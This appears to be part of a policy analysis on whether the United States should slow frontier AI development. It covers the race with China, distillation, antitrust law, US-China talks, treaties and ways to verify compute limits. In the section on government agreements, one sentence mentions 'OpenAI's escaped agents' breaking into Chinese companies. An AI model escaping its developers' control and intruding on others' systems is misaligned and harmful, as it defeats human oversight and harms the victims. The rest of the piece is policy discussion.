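### Whether a US slowdown would hand China the lead

American officials usually object to a slowdown because of China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In June, David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Demis Hassabis had estimated about six months in January. These are judgements rather than measurements, but both men put the lead at less than a year.

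Amodei accepts much of the argument. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In November he still cited the need to stay ahead of authoritarian states as a reason not to pause.

How soon China would catch up depends on how much each country slows:

months until China catches up = lead ÷ (China's speed − US speed)

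Suppose the United States leads China by eight months, and China advances as fast as the United States did before slowing down. China would catch up in eight months if American developers stopped completely, but in 24 if they slowed to two-thirds of their old speed. A moderate slowdown can therefore last much longer than eight months before China catches up.

It is less clear what the United States would lose at that point. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the country can't simply stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A slightly better model does not by itself bring military dominance, which also takes factories, energy and allies. Bauschard also questions whether the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant.

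The effect on safety of losing the lead depends mainly on how careful the new leader would be. Suppose a slowdown lowers the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but has a one-in-five chance of handing the lead to a rival whose AI is 10 points more likely to cause one. The two effects cancel out. Much of the disagreement about China is over these three numbers, and nobody has good evidence for any of them.

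### Distillation and open-weight models

Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. To distil a stronger model, a company sends it many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to give similar answers. The company gets some of the benefit of the other developer's research without repeating it.

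If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, an American slowdown can take much longer to use up the American lead. Suppose half of China's progress depends on American progress. When American developers slow to two-thirds speed, Chinese developers then slow to five-sixths, and an eight-month lead lasts 48 months instead of the 24 it would last if Chinese developers kept their full speed. If China's progress came entirely from copying, it would never overtake the United States.

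Nobody knows how much distillation has helped China narrow the gap. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. China trails by much less in models than in computing power. Heavy copying could explain this, but so could the efficient training methods that DeepSeek developed itself.

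Copying is more useful for catching up than for overtaking. During an American slowdown, Chinese companies could go on distilling the models already on sale, so they would feel little effect until they had learned most of what they could from those models. The reply by Lifland and colleagues is therefore weaker for a delay of a few months than for a delay of years, when a follower would have to find more of its own improvements. Holding back a release affects outsiders at once, because they can't distil an unreleased model, whereas slowing research affects them only when the next model arrives late.

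Open-weight models cause a different kind of leakage. When American customers switch to a downloadable Chinese model, American developers lose revenue that would have paid for research. But American developers, like Chinese ones, can study the published weights and build on them, so the United States can't fall very far behind as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models.

### Why companies say they need legal cover

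Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If AI companies agree to improve their models more slowly, their customers get worse products than they would have if the companies had competed, much as customers pay more when a cartel agrees to produce less.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the society said would lead to unsafe construction. The court held that a defendant can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In April 2026, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, told AI companies to be careful about sharing information and working together (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

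In September, Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration dismissed this as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Sacks also refused to support a waiver in September, because he thought any company worried about its models could slow down alone. Hanley and Rao (2026) likewise call the exemption request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but they still want safety talks and propose a structure for them.

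The companies had feared lawsuits, and on 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or secret witnesses and rely almost entirely on executives' public statements. Two days after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew of the legal risk.

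The plaintiffs argue that the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable (Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026)), and they want three times their losses, which the law allows. If 50 million subscribers each lost $2 a month for six months, their losses would total $600 million and the companies would owe $1.8 billion. The plaintiffs would have to prove that an agreement existed and that it harmed them, and executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to act on it.

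The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking the government for regulation, and regulation would solve the problem more reliably than a waiver. If Congress required every developer to observe the same waiting period, companies would be obeying a law and would not need an agreement with their rivals. A promise from the Justice Department not to prosecute would protect companies less, because customers could still sue. The administration has refused both a waiver and a compulsory slowdown, so companies can only slow down separately.

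### Domestic rules first, a treaty first, or no slowdown

Lifland and colleagues proposed in August that the United States start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries as early as it can. They think the government could begin with almost no preparation. American auditors would practice checking compliance before anyone asked China to accept the same inspections. Amodei's three steps also start with domestic action.

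Reaching an international agreement before regulating at home would protect the American lead, because neither the United States nor its rival would slow down until both did. *AI 2040*, an earlier scenario by the same researchers, puts international coordination before serious domestic regulation. But treaties often take years to negotiate, and if developers continue at full speed until one is ready, they may build the dangerous models before it takes effect.

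In December Lifland argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, American developers would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so domestic rules can't be enough.

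The Trump administration opposes a slowdown. Its position avoids the lost benefits and other harms of delay and keeps the US lead, but it works only if safety research can keep up with AI progress without extra time. It also gives China no reason to slow down.

The choice depends partly on how long a delay people want. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by about four months, less than either estimate of the American lead. The United States could adopt that much alone and probably stay ahead, but it could not do so with Lifland's delay of many years, even if China's reliance on copying slowed it considerably.

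### What governments have agreed or proposed

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments. If OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into Chinese companies in July, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A direct warning could prevent that mistake. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before such a crisis.

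The channel has no known rules for when to use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The two governments plan to exchange methods for testing models before release, but have not committed to slowing development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

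BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Bessent said they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But on the same day, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

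Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global agreement on AI oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

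| Initiative | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Talks on risks, exchange of testing methods, warnings about serious incidents | The two governments have agreed to talk and to set up the channel, with no limit on development |
| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Signatories have made a promise without deadlines or common risk limits |
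| UN Secretary-General's call | A global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight | Nothing yet |
| Manchester Compact | Human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, beneficial use | Nothing yet, since Britain has still to negotiate it |

None of the four would slow a developer down, but they could make a later slowdown easier, because governments that already exchange testing methods and incident reports would have less to negotiate.

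### How to verify a slowdown

Governments that agreed to slow down would want proof that the others had done so. Inspectors could first count chips using the records of the few companies that make them, then look for data centres. A site with 100,000 advanced chips uses roughly 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. A site with 5,000 chips uses about 7 megawatts and could be mistaken for a factory. But at the speed per chip assumed earlier, it would need 19 months to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

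Small sites are therefore manageable, but chips missing from the records could be a serious problem. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China. If someone assembled all of these chips in one place, they could finish the same run in under five days. Inspectors would need to find most of them before they could trust any count.

Inspectors who know where the chips are must still find out what they are being used for. They could examine the operator's logs and repeat a random sample of the computations to see whether the results match. They could also check the connections between chips. A large pre-training run needs fast connections across the whole site, while serving customers needs them only within small groups of chips, so a country could remove some of the connections between groups and keep its services running. Reinforcement learning is harder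 to detect this way, because the model spends much of the training attempting tasks, which looks a lot like serving customers.

A ban on large pre-training runs would be the easiest rule to verify abroad. Inspectors would have to sort a foreign company's experiments by purpose to verify a cap on research computing, and know which model its staff were using to verify a waiting period. Either check would expose commercial secrets and perhaps military ones. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's report even though it had invited the evaluators, and neither the US nor China is likely to be more open with the other's inspectors.

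Verification can be imperfect as long as it reveals cheating before the cheater gains too much. If China secretly resumed full-speed development while American developers remained paused, it would gain about a month on them every month. If the United States started with an eight-month lead and inspections exposed the cheating within three months, it would still be about five months ahead and could resume development. If its lead were only two months, China could overtake it before the same inspections exposed the cheating.
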